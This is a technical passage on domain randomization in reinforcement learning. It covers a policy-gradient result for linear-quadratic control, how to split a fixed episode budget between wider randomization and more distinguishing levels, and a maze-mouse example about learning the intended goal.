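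A wide range can also make the best compromise hard to find. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient descent on the average cost of several sampled linear systems. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent reaches the best controller for a single system. That proof doesn't carry over to an average, where the gradients from different systems can cancel out before the controller is optimal. The paper restores the guarantee by requiring the systems to be similar. Even in the most favourable case, the matrices A and B of any two systems may differ by no more than about two millionths. Robot simulators vary far more than that and training often succeeds, so the requirement reflects the limits of the proof rather than a practical maximum.

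The method also needs a starting controller that keeps all the sampled systems stable, which is harder to find the more the systems differ. Fujinami and colleagues solve this with a kind of curriculum that gives later costs little weight at first and gradually increases that weight.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of episodes, a designer may have to choose between widening the ranges and including more distinguishing levels. Suppose the mouse has 10,000 training episodes and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of them, which gives 100 distinguishing levels. Each wall colour appears in about ten of those levels if there are ten colours, but in only about two if there are 50.

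Whether extra wall colours do harm depends on how the mouse learns. If it recognizes cheese in front of any wall, it can learn the same thing from all 100 levels, and the extra colours do no harm. But randomized agents sometimes learn separate solutions. Slaoui and colleagues compared how randomized agents behaved in two versions of a small grid world with two equally good paths. The versions differed only in one irrelevant number, yet the agents took the same path in both only 86% of the time. A mouse that learns about each wall colour separately might need five times as many distinguishing levels when the number of colours rises from ten to 50.

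Giving more episodes to the revealing levels does little harm to performance on the other levels when those are easy. In Mehta and colleagues' landing task, training only on weak engines did not reduce performance with stronger engines, because every policy could land with a strong engine. A mouse trained only in mazes with the cheese away from the corner would probably also find cheese in the corner, provided that the cheese was sometimes near the corner during training.

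The designer can avoid much of the conflict for colours and textures by using augmentation or Slaoui's penalty, which mainly add computation, and saving the simulated episodes for moving the cheese. Friction still has to vary in the simulator, but a few measurements of the real floor could justify a narrower range and free episodes for distinguishing levels.
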